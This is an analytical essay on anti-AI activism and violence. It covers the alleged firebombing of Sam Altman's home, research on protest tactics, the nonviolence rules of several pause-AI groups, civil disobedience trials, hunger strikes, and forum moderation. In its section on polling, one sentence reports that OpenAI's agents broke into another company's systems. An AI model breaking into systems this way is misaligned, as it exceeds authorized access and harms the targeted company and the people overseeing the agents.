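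In Lubrano's examples, little of the violence depends on a fear of superintelligence. On the night shots were fired at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, and cut power to arms factories. A few days earlier, police in Rome had detained a man who allegedly planned attacks inspired by Kaczynski. Earlier in 2026, a group called Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged Tesla in 2024, burned cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. Lubrano traces such attacks to several movements, including insurrectionary anarchism and eco-fascism, which share a belief that technology threatens people's livelihoods, their sense of what it means to be human, or their survival.

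Lubrano describes a quiet rise in anti-technology extremism over the past 15 years. He may be right, but he also says nobody has built a comprehensive worldwide database of the attacks, and existing databases often misclassify them. Without a count, it is hard to tell whether violence has increased or is just getting more attention. Some of his evidence on the Altman case is also weaker than he suggests. He writes that Moreno-Gama "openly and somewhat explicitly" called for violence in a podcast interview, but in the recording Moreno-Gama said nobody should take such talk too literally.

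Veilleux-Lepage has a broader theory of how AI could lead to violence. As Tech Policy Press summarizes it, AI creates grievances about work, about government and corporate power, and about personal life. These grievances are made worse by an "accountability gap", because it is often unclear who is responsible when an AI system harms someone, and by a "tempo problem", because the technology changes faster than the institutions that might offer a remedy. For instance, a worker who loses a job to software may be unable to find who made the decision, and may attack a visible person or building instead. The theory fits the shots at Gibson's home, where a local official stood in for a distant industry. But it would fit almost any other target equally well, so one matching case is little evidence for it.

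Both researchers warn against treating campaigners for regulation, or neighbors of a proposed data center, as extremists. Lubrano thinks ignoring or repressing them could strengthen the grievances that extremists exploit. Veilleux-Lepage defended New York's temporary halt to data-center construction on similar grounds, because it gives officials time to publish studies of environmental effects. He doesn't regard such regulation as a concession to violence.

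### Why a few cases cannot settle the question

Far more people fear that AI will cause human extinction than have ever attacked anyone over it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 33% of Americans, or more than 80 million adults, saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction. Only one person, Moreno-Gama, faces charges for an attack apparently motivated mainly by that fear. Even if warnings about extinction made violence ten times more likely, nearly everyone who heard them would remain nonviolent. A single case is too little evidence to tell whether warnings have that effect or none at all.

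A proper test of whether extinction warnings lead to violence would compare people who hear them with similar people who don't. The public record contains only cases in which somebody attacks and reporters then look for what the suspect had read. Reporters will find extinction warnings whenever the attacker was interested in AI, whether or not the warnings contributed to the attack. Because the search starts with attackers, it leaves out anyone who heard the same warnings, joined a march and felt less desperate afterwards.

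Nearly a third of the 119 attackers in *Bombing Alone* had a history of mental illness. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill found that the odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher for lone attackers than for terrorists who belonged to groups. Their ideas still matter, because a person in crisis often takes up fears that are already common. Warnings about AI might therefore influence whom a disturbed person attacks without increasing the number of attacks. If so, calmer language about AI would shift some of the danger from people like Altman to others instead of removing it.

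Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. He had also talked about Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the executive Brian Thompson for reasons unrelated to extinction. In an Emerson College poll taken about a week after the killing, 41% of voters under 30 called it completely or somewhat acceptable. Someone could have learned from that reaction that killing an executive brings admiration, and learned from AI campaigners only which executive to fear. Nobody outside the case has enough evidence to separate these influences.

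### Studies of apocalyptic belief

The closest research on the general question is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and used it to survey 1,409 American adults from six religious and nonreligious groups. The questionnaire measures how soon people expect the world to end, whether humans or a divine force will cause it, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. Nearly a third of the American adults surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetime.

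Each participant then read about one randomly assigned kind of global risk, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near rated the risk as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action against it. People who expected humans to cause the end also took the risks more seriously, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for conservatism, neuroticism and conspiratorial thinking.

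Whether this survey shows that fear of extinction makes people more extreme depends heavily on the definition of extreme action. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three options: devoting 10% of the country's GDP to the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. The first is a budget decision and the second is state enforcement. Only the third might involve private violence, and it is very different from burning down one man's house. Tech Policy Press goes well beyond what the survey measured when it writes that a sense of looming apocalypse can lead to greater "willingness to commit extreme actions".

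The survey also can't show that the beliefs caused the support, since people drawn to drastic action may find apocalyptic stories more appealing. Participants were split among five risks, so only about 280 would have answered about technology.

Other studies cover only some of the steps by which warnings could lead to attacks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of people who attended a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to 70%. The audience was self-selected and there was no comparison group, but the result suggests that a single event can increase concern among people who are already worried. The published results cover beliefs and priorities, but not views on violence.

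*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which extinction risk was the least effective theme for getting them to take civic action and threats to jobs and children were the most effective. This gives campaigners who want big crowds a reason to talk about other things. It doesn't show that extinction warnings are safe, because an argument that leaves most people unmoved could still strongly affect a few.

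The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe's *Fueling the Fire* (2014) came closer to testing how language affects support for violence. People read political messages that differed only in whether they used mild fighting metaphors. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. If this carries over to AI, calling developers murderers may be riskier than giving a numerical estimate of the chance of extinction, though Kalmoe measured opinions, not behavior. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to read warnings about AI and then asked whether they would approve of attacks on AI companies.

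### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

There is much more research on whether violence works. The best-known study is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Stop AI's founders cited Chenoweth's research. The book compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

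Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often mainly because more people join them. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000. Parents, pensioners and cautious people will join a march but not a guerrilla army. A large and varied crowd is also more likely to include relatives of soldiers and officials, who may then refuse to follow orders.

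Critics have raised several problems:

- Rebels may take up arms mainly against the most brutal governments, where any campaign would probably fail. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this, but nobody can measure every relevant difference between countries.
- A peaceful movement that the police crush before it reaches 1,000 people never enters the data, which could make nonviolence look more successful than it is.
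- Many campaigns that count as nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), studied 103 undemocratic countries and found that riots went along with political liberalization.
- Success has become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though only 8% of violent ones had.

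The third criticism is that the study compares mostly unarmed movements with armed ones, so it provides little evidence about how a small amount of violence affects a peaceful movement. This is the most serious criticism for anyone who cites the book as proof that all violence backfires. The treaty PauseAI wants would also have to be negotiated, which a crowd can't do by itself, even one that can bring down a president in a week.

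### Protest and votes in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, a setting closer to that of most anti-AI groups today. He compared presidential votes in nearby counties and found that the Democratic share rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points where protests had been nonviolent. Nonviolent protest also led newspapers and Congress to pay more attention to civil rights, especially when police or mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, coverage shifted to crime and disorder.

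Wasow used rainfall to estimate how riots changed votes, because places that had riots already differed from places that didn't. Riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, but rain kept people indoors in some places. Rainfall doesn't depend on local politics, so wetter and drier counties should otherwise have been similar. He estimated that violent protest shifted white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points that November, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

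The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is. The method also assumes that rain affected the vote only through the riots. Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* lists nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might break this assumption. Voters don't always react to riots in the same way. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, found that people in Los Angeles became more supportive of public school spending after the 1992 riot. Many of the rioters' neighbors shared their grievance about police and poverty.

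### Radical flanks

Researchers disagree about whether violence by a movement's more extreme part, called the radical flank, makes moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredits everyone. After the attack on Altman's home, Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told CNN that radical outbursts can give moderates more credibility, and that the movement was "gaining visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe.

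For *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had 800 people read about a clash between anti-racist protesters and white nationalists. When the anti-racists used violence, readers found them less reasonable, supported them less and supported the white nationalists more. An attack can therefore win sympathy for the victims' side even when that side is very unpopular, and AI companies are much more popular than white nationalists.

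Their second study, *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Across two experiments on animal rights and climate change, 2,772 people read about a moderate group alongside a second group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the 

moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because those tactics made the moderate group seem less radical. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

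The two results are compatible. Violence hurts the group that uses it but can help a separate, nonviolent group. But the participants read short descriptions on a screen, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately afterwards. Evidence from real events is mixed. In a British survey of about 1,400 people, support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53% after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway, which was disruptive but not violent. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 largely nonviolent campaigns and found no general benefit from an armed movement alongside them. Peaceful campaigns tended to have lower participation when there were also armed groups, and so had worse chances of success.

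The benefit also depends on the audience seeing two separate groups. After the April attack, some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", a label PauseAI disputes. People who believed them would have seen no contrast between PauseAI and the attacker, so the 2018 result would be the better guide to their reaction.

### How far this applies to a lone attacker

None of these studies is about a lone attacker with a petrol bomb. Chenoweth and Stephan excluded anything so small, and Wasow's riots involved crowds who lived with the injustice they were protesting. A lone attacker has no members to lose and can't paralyze a city. Wasow's finding about news coverage is the most likely to apply, because reporters will treat a firebombing as a crime story whoever commits it. Participation could also fall if people avoid marches because they expect violence or a heavy police presence.

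Research suggests that small groups and individual attackers rarely change policy through violence. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) examined 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist organizations and found that they achieved 7% of their 42 policy goals. The sample overrepresents groups that were still fighting, since successful ones may no longer be on the list, but 7% is very low even allowing for that.

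Violence against American abortion providers is probably the nearest parallel, because individuals carried out many of the attacks, which targeted particular workplaces. In *Aftershocks* (2011), Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer examined more than 300 acts of extreme violence between 1973 and 2003. Attacks reduced abortion services in the areas where they happened, but many women traveled elsewhere, so the overall reduction was much smaller. If AI researchers would move to other companies, as Yudkowsky argues, scaring them away from one laboratory would probably accomplish even less.

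### Polls before and after April 2026

Many Americans already disliked AI before the attacks. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from mid-March 2026 in which 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,099 people in the week before the shots at Gibson's home, and 54% described themselves as cautious about advances in AI.

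Many Americans still disliked AI after the firebombing. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that less than two weeks after the attack, 28% viewed Altman unfavorably and 18% favorably. Nearly a third had not heard of him, so many Americans had probably paid little attention to it. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who said AI was having a negative effect on society reached 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

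The attacks evidently did not improve public opinion of AI, but these polls don't show that they helped the campaign against it. Opinion was already turning against AI before April. Between April and September, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, and either event could explain the later figures better than the gate fire. The pollsters also asked about AI and its executives, whereas the research on radical flanks concerns support for campaign groups. To test that research's predictions, pollsters would have had to ask the same people about PauseAI before and after the attack, and nobody seems to have done so.

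## What the groups' nonviolence commitments allow and forbid

The public is more likely to distinguish peaceful campaigners from attackers if the campaigners make clear promises and keep them. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI have each renounced violence in a written rule or signed pledge. These commitments all rule out throwing a petrol bomb at someone's house. Stop AI has chained an office door shut, which PauseAI and PauseAI US forbid because it is illegal.

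### The written rules

PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* is a pledge for anyone who joins one of its demonstrations. Protesters promise to avoid "any form of physical or verbal aggression", obey every applicable law, and follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* covers all the group's events and online spaces. It bans stalking, deliberate intimidation and threats, and counts sharing someone's private information as a threat. PauseAI also reminds applicants for its software team to sign a volunteer agreement, but it is unclear what that agreement says about violence.

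After the OpenAI lockdown of November 2025, PauseAI US described its rules in a statement, which a forum post reprinted along with WIRED's report on the incident. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to be nonviolent and follow the law. Organizers check protesters' signs and reject any with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. They also ban figurative language that could sound like a threat, and assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. Stop AI's mock execution outside an office would have broken several of these rules.

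Stop AI's commitment is much shorter. In its proposal, the group promises never to turn violent, says it will condemn anyone who does, and urges people to do everything possible "short of violence" to stop AI. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on LessWrong, dates the policy to the group's founding. Goldman reports that after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Stop AI told the public that its current leadership was committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". The word "statements" is significant because one of the group's founders had once written about developers getting a bullet through the head.

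Pull the Plug advocates direct action, according to the Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted. The group does not appear to have published a nonviolence rule. Its known protests have consisted of banners, shouting and speeches.

| | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI | Pull the Plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When adopted | Undated; in force by February 2026 | Undated; in force by November 2025 | 2024, when it was founded | No published rule known |
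| Whom it binds | Everyone at its protests and events and in its online spaces | Volunteers; sign rules cover all protesters | The group and activists it works with | Unclear |
| Whether people sign | Volunteers sign an agreement; protesters make a pledge | Volunteers sign | No signed pledge known | Unclear |
| Threats and harassment | Forbids both, along with verbal aggression | Forbids anything that could sound like a threat | Renounces violence in statements; no specific rule on harassment known | Unclear |
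| Property damage | Not named, but the duty to obey the law covers it | Same as PauseAI | Not named | Unclear |
| Lawbreaking | Forbidden | Forbidden | Accepts arrest for civil disobedience | Advocates direct action, which may be legal or illegal |

PauseAI and PauseAI US have a rule about obeying the law, which forbids smashing a window whether or not that counts as violence. Stop AI gave up that rule, and its proposal doesn't define "violence", so a member who thinks violence means only hurting people could conclude that cutting a data center's power cable is allowed. Stop AI has never acted as if it believed this, and it constantly describes its methods as peaceful, but a sentence renouncing sabotage would remove the doubt.

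PauseAI's protest pledge covers only what people do at PauseAI protests, so someone who marched lawfully with PauseAI one day and blocked a door with Stop AI the next would not obviously have broken it. PauseAI US is stricter. It held a lawful protest outside OpenAI on February 12, 2024, with Sam Kirchner, who ran a group called No AGI at the time, but it broke with him and Guido Reichstadter once they wanted to do things like chain themselves to the company's doors.

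### The blockade of February 2025 and the trial

A year after that joint protest, Stop AI did chain OpenAI's doors. It announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest on February 22, 2025, and police arrested three, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) describes the trial evidence. The protesters chained the front door with a large padlock and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. When they refused to move, officers cited them and cut the chain.

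The offer of the sidewalk would have let the protesters keep displaying their signs and warning about extinction, as long as they stopped blocking the door. The case was about the blocking, so a jury could convict them without objecting to anything they said about AI.

In June 2026, a jury found Wynd Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. In California, the last offense also covers refusing to leave an unlawful assembly, and none of the reported evidence describes fighting. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered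 her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could pay off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service.

Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her because the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had testified for her. But the jury could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still convicted her. A necessity defense in California requires an emergency, the lack of an adequate legal alternative, and a reasonable belief that the crime will help prevent the harm. Kaufmyn could have lobbied or marched, and locking one company's door on a Saturday was very unlikely to prevent human extinction. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes the AI safety researcher David Krueger as saying that the jury rejected the defense. The verdict is weak evidence about whether ordinary people think superintelligence is dangerous.

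District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". The padlock gives some basis to her claim of danger, though it sounds exaggerated for a sit-in at a closed office. A chained door can trap people in a fire, whereas protesters sitting in front of an unlocked door can get up. Some employees were apparently at work, since IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* reports that OpenAI employees called 911. PauseAI US objected specifically to blocking people's way out.

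Stop AI members sat in front of the doors again on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The reports don't mention a chain. San Francisco police arrested four of the protesters at the building owner's request and released them with citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. It is unclear whether prosecutors have filed charges. Earlier that day, a separate, lawful rally outside the building called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors. Speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier, and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

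Civil disobedience against AI companies has also spread to groups with other concerns. On August 10, 2026, more than 30 students went to OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington after a training session held by the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and QuitGPT. Police arrested 13 of the students after they occupied the lobby for two hours, according to Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026). The students talked about jobs, drinking water and the industry's political spending. It is unclear whether QuitGPT or the organizers of the November rally have written nonviolence rules.

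### The subpoena and the stay-away order

Some of Stop AI's best-known confrontations are harder to classify than a sit-in. In November 2025, a defense investigator walked onstage at a San Francisco theater to serve Altman with a subpoena, interrupting his conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Serving a subpoena is an ordinary legal task, and lawyers often have trouble reaching famous people. Nobody appears to have accused the investigator of a crime, so this wasn't civil disobedience, and a rule requiring protesters to obey the law would not clearly forbid it.

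The delivery was also a publicity stunt. Stop AI boasted about it on X, and the video made national news. For a few seconds, Altman and his guards may not have known whether the man approaching him was dangerous, which is a real harm even if his purpose was legal. The Pull the Plug member who climbed on a chair at an AI conference was not there on legal business, but was probably less alarming. A group that wants to avoid frightening people therefore needs to consider more than whether an action is legal.

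Reichstadter had already left Stop AI when officers jailed him in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, so any return was not the group's act. It is unclear how the allegation ended. PauseAI's rules would forbid such a return at one of its protests, but Stop AI's written promise of nonviolence would not, because walking onto a company's property is not violent.

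It is debatable whether defying a judge's order counts as civil disobedience. People who practice civil disobedience usually cite their willingness to accept punishment as evidence that they respect the law in general, and defying a judge weakens that claim. Still, the tradition does include such defiance. In 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite a court order and went to jail for it. The practical objection is stronger, because a judge who sees one protester ignore a condition of release may be less willing to release the next one.

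Kaufmyn's lawyer, by contrast, planned to challenge her order in court. Kaufmyn said Stop AI had already begun to turn its attention from the companies to City Hall, because legislators "need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party. But three months after she went to jail, the group was blocking Anthropic's entrance, and Reichstadter was there with a megaphone, introducing himself as a co-founder. He called the blockade "the first step in mobilizing the mass collective action" that could end AI development. Stop AI had said in April that it removed him, but evidently he could still speak at its protests.

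### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter's other form of protest, the hunger strike, breaks no law and blocks nobody's way. None of the written rules forbids it, although PauseAI asks protesters to keep all participants safe, which might make its organizers reluctant to run one. A hunger strike can still put heavy pressure on a company, because people may blame the company if the striker dies.

On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, living on water, vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reports that two men soon began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did the same, which is much easier to agree to than stopping alone. DeepMind did not respond.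 Trazzi ended his strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. The other man, Denys Sheremet, continued for a while, and Reichstadter coached him by video call on what to take. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, and Morgan writes that Anthropic had not responded either.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic on about November 23, 2026. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* lists Callender's demands that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement, stop training and developing AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a notice titled "AI might kill everyone" on its products. A second person joined on the second day, and several others sat with Callender around empty plates on Thanksgiving.

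A company that had just sold shares to the public was unlikely to agree to this, so the strike depends almost entirely on publicity, as Callender seems to know. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go more than 40 days, and reports that he planned to protest at OpenAI next. He also asked Californians to phone the governor and request a legislative session on RSI, a much more achievable goal.

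Forty days without food is dangerous, since the ten Irish republican prisoners who starved to death in 1981 survived only 46 to 73 days. Callender has said he will stop if his health falls below limits he has set, which is wise, but it also means Anthropic can expect the strike to end even if the company concedes nothing. Hunger strikes fit all of the groups' promises of nonviolence, because those promises are about harm to other people and a hunger striker threatens nobody else. But a movement that tells frightened young people the world is ending should also worry about how much they will harm themselves.

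### How many people are willing to risk arrest

On Callender's tenth day without food, the San Francisco news site Mission Local asked whether the movement was ready for drastic measures. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between AI safety advocates' warnings of urgent danger and their openness to such measures.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic on November 19, but police arrested only four. About 20 people came to the press conference at which Kaufmyn announced her sentence. PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking, had 681 volunteer sign-ups in a single week that September. Stop AI claimed in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of advanced AI with the barricades it planned, but more than two years after announcing its first sit-in, the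 group has not found enough people to try it.

Many advocates hold back because they think breaking the law would hurt the cause. Whether they are right depends on the benefits and harms of civil disobedience.

### The case for civil disobedience

Stop AI's main argument is that campaigners should act as if superintelligence is a year or two away, because little is lost if they are wrong, whereas everyone may die if they wrongly assume they have decades. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that sitting in a doorway works better than lobbying. Someone with only a year to get a treaty might sensibly spend all of it on lobbying.

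As evidence that barricades work, the proposal credits Just Stop Oil with making Britain stop issuing new oil and gas licenses, which overstates the group's role. The Labour Party had promised to end new licenses before it won the 2024 election, for reasons that included climate policy and its own politics. The blockades may have helped by keeping the subject in the news, but other campaigners, scientists and voters were pushing for the same policy.

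Others defend civil disobedience mainly as a way to get attention. Kaufmyn said she wanted to "sound the alarm". In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organizer hoped that a small group could be a persistent nuisance to the company and draw attention to its recklessness, but thought that stopping AI would take many communities working together. Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, writes that many people feel Kaufmyn did what all citizens should be doing. He also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who found it farcical that a 69-year-old woman went to jail for peaceful protest while AI executives who warn of extinction did not.

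Kaufmyn's jailing drew coverage as far away as India, and Krueger said Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". But Parks broke an unjust segregation rule to protest that rule, so anyone who heard about her arrest could see what she was protesting. Kaufmyn broke a trespassing law she presumably doesn't object to, and people who hear about her arrest still need an explanation of how it relates to AI. Parks's arrest also led to a boycott by tens of thousands of people, while Gazetteer SF found that Stop AI was struggling to gain support in San Francisco even as public anger about AI grew.

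Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman after the attack on Altman's home that nonviolent organizing matters because it gives people "something other than violence to do". A 28-year-old bartender who helped disrupt the Nvidia dinner in London similarly wanted to show people they don't have to feel powerless. PauseAI makes almost the same argument for lawful protest, so the argument supports civil disobedience only if some people would find marching and lobbying too tame. Stop AI's founders did, but nobody has measured whether sit-ins keep people like them away from violence.

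### The case against it

PauseAI thinks the movement needs trust more than disruption. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they can't stop. PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in that industry, and the group wants citizens, politicians and companies to negotiate together. An engineer who privately agrees with PauseAI may become less willing to say so after protesters chain the office door shut. PauseAI also tells members, in a statement of its values, to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often dismiss its concerns as crazy.

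Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has a similar concern about politicians. She was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when news of the April attack broke, and she ended up answering questions about the suspect instead. She described the work she was proud of as "democratic change through democratic means". A lawmaker can meet a law-abiding group with little political risk, but may be embarrassed by meeting people on trial for blockading a company.

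It is unclear how much access or support a group loses by breaking the law. No lawmaker is known to have canceled a meeting with PauseAI US because of Stop AI's sit-ins. The British survey taken after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway suggests that disruption doesn't necessarily hurt a movement's lawful groups. PauseAI US may therefore benefit from Stop AI's existence, even though it is right to forbid its own members to use the same tactics. Kaufmyn's plan to lobby Mandelman after a conviction will be a small test of whether people who break the law lose access themselves.

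Krueger doubts that protests will sway many of Anthropic's employees, some of whom he says have "really drunk the Kool-Aid". If he is right, PauseAI's hope of persuading insiders is also less likely to be realized, though Coxon's resignation shows that some do change their minds.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that the views and actions of groups like PauseAI and Stop AI can lead to radicalization. Since she includes PauseAI, which obeys the law, she seems to object less to sit-ins than to telling people they are about to die. Of the three people charged over Stop AI's protests, only Kirchner allegedly gave up on nonviolence, but three cases are too few to show whether breaking a minor law makes someone more likely to break a serious one.

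Stop AI raises a more specific worry. In its proposal, the group admits that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work" and rejects violence mainly because it considers violence even less effective. A year of fruitless blockades could undermine that argument. At their vigil, the group's newer leaders called the lives of AI company employees sacred, which is a better reason to reject violence because it holds even if every blockade fails.

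## How the groups enforce nonviolence

Calling AI employees' lives sacred protects them only if someone acts when a member stops believing it. The best test so far is the case of Daniel Moreno-Gama, who allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026. He had previously posted on the forums of PauseAI and Stop AI, which both renounce violence. Volunteers at each group noticed something he wrote and responded as their rules required, but neither response prevented the attack.

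### Screening volunteers

PauseAI lets people in before it checks them. According to its growth strategy, a newcomer fills in a form that asks where they are from and how they can help, then gets an invitation to the Discord server, where most of the group's work happens. Members of an onboarding team get in touch afterwards and offer a one-on-one call, according to PauseAI's *Organization*. Only someone who finds a team and signs the volunteer agreement formally becomes a volunteer and can get a PauseAI email address.

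Moreno-Gama joined the Discord server, but PauseAI says he had no role, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate PauseAI US, told Goldman that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". She also said her side vets volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

Vetting of this kind keeps strangers away from a group's money, contact lists and name. Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", which would have been accurate if he had been answering email from a PauseAI address. But an attacker who works alone needs none of those things, and a person who intends to hurt someone can still sign a promise not to. A signed promise is still useful because the group can expel a volunteer who breaks it without first arguing about whether the rule applied to them.

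Screening new members also misses people who change after they join. Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, so nobody there was in a position to screen him, and his friends believed him when he said he was committed to nonviolence. A careful interviewer might have had doubts. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt, found earlier statements in which he treated his belief that OpenAI was going to kill everyone as justification for almost anything he did.

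The work also grows with the movement. PauseAI received 681 volunteer sign-ups in one week of September 2026. If every call took half an hour, that week's calls alone would have kept eight or nine people busy full time. PauseAI could keep newcomers off its server until someone has called them, but it depends on unpaid help, and its *Values* treats a server that anyone can join as part of being open with the public. A closed server would have kept Moreno-Gama out, but then no moderator would have seen what he wrote.

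### Moderating forums

Most campaign forums check messages only after they appear. The *Online Community Guidelines* (2024) of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, call this "reactive moderation". PauseAI's server seems to work the same way, since moderators flagged Moreno-Gama's message after he had posted it.

He joined the server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages in that time. PauseAI says that none contained an explicit call to violence, but that its moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him as a precaution. This was apparently his post of December 3, 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder reports that a moderator told him calls for violence would get him banned. Warning him instead of banning him was reasonable given what the moderator could see, since he might have meant a march or a bomb, and a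 ban would have been harsh if he meant a march.

Moderators can keep forum members from encouraging each other toward violence and can catch a threat that names a target, but they don't see what members write elsewhere. Between January and March 2026, Moreno-Gama published six long posts on Substack. One, "A Eulogy for Man", praises a figure he calls the Warrior, who is "not only willing to die for his Ideas, but willing to kill too". The passage is about people who fight in wars and is not a threat, but it is more worrying than anything PauseAI says it saw. A volunteer moderator would have had to go looking for it, and had little reason to look into a man who posted once or twice a month.

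PauseAI asks members to use public channels instead of private messages where they can. It gives transparency as the reason, but public channels also let moderators see and respond to what members say.

### Why screens flag mostly harmless people

Dangerous people are so rare that even a very good screen would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, one of whom is dangerous. A moderator or a piece of software screens everyone, catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 500 people. These figures are invented, and the screen's accuracy is probably much better than anyone could achieve by reading Discord posts.

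The screen would wrongly flag about 500 of the 9,999 harmless members and have a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous one. The chance that any particular flagged person is dangerous is therefore 0.9 divided by roughly 501, which is about 0.2%, or one in 550.

That is 18 times the risk posed by a member picked at random, so a flag is some evidence of danger. How a group should respond depends on how much the response would hurt a harmless person. Moderators could reasonably send all 500 people a polite warning. Banning them would push hundreds of frightened people out of a community that urges restraint, and if moderators gave the police all 500 names, officers would have little chance of picking out the one dangerous person. For a flagged person to have an even chance of being dangerous, the screen would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless member in 11,000.

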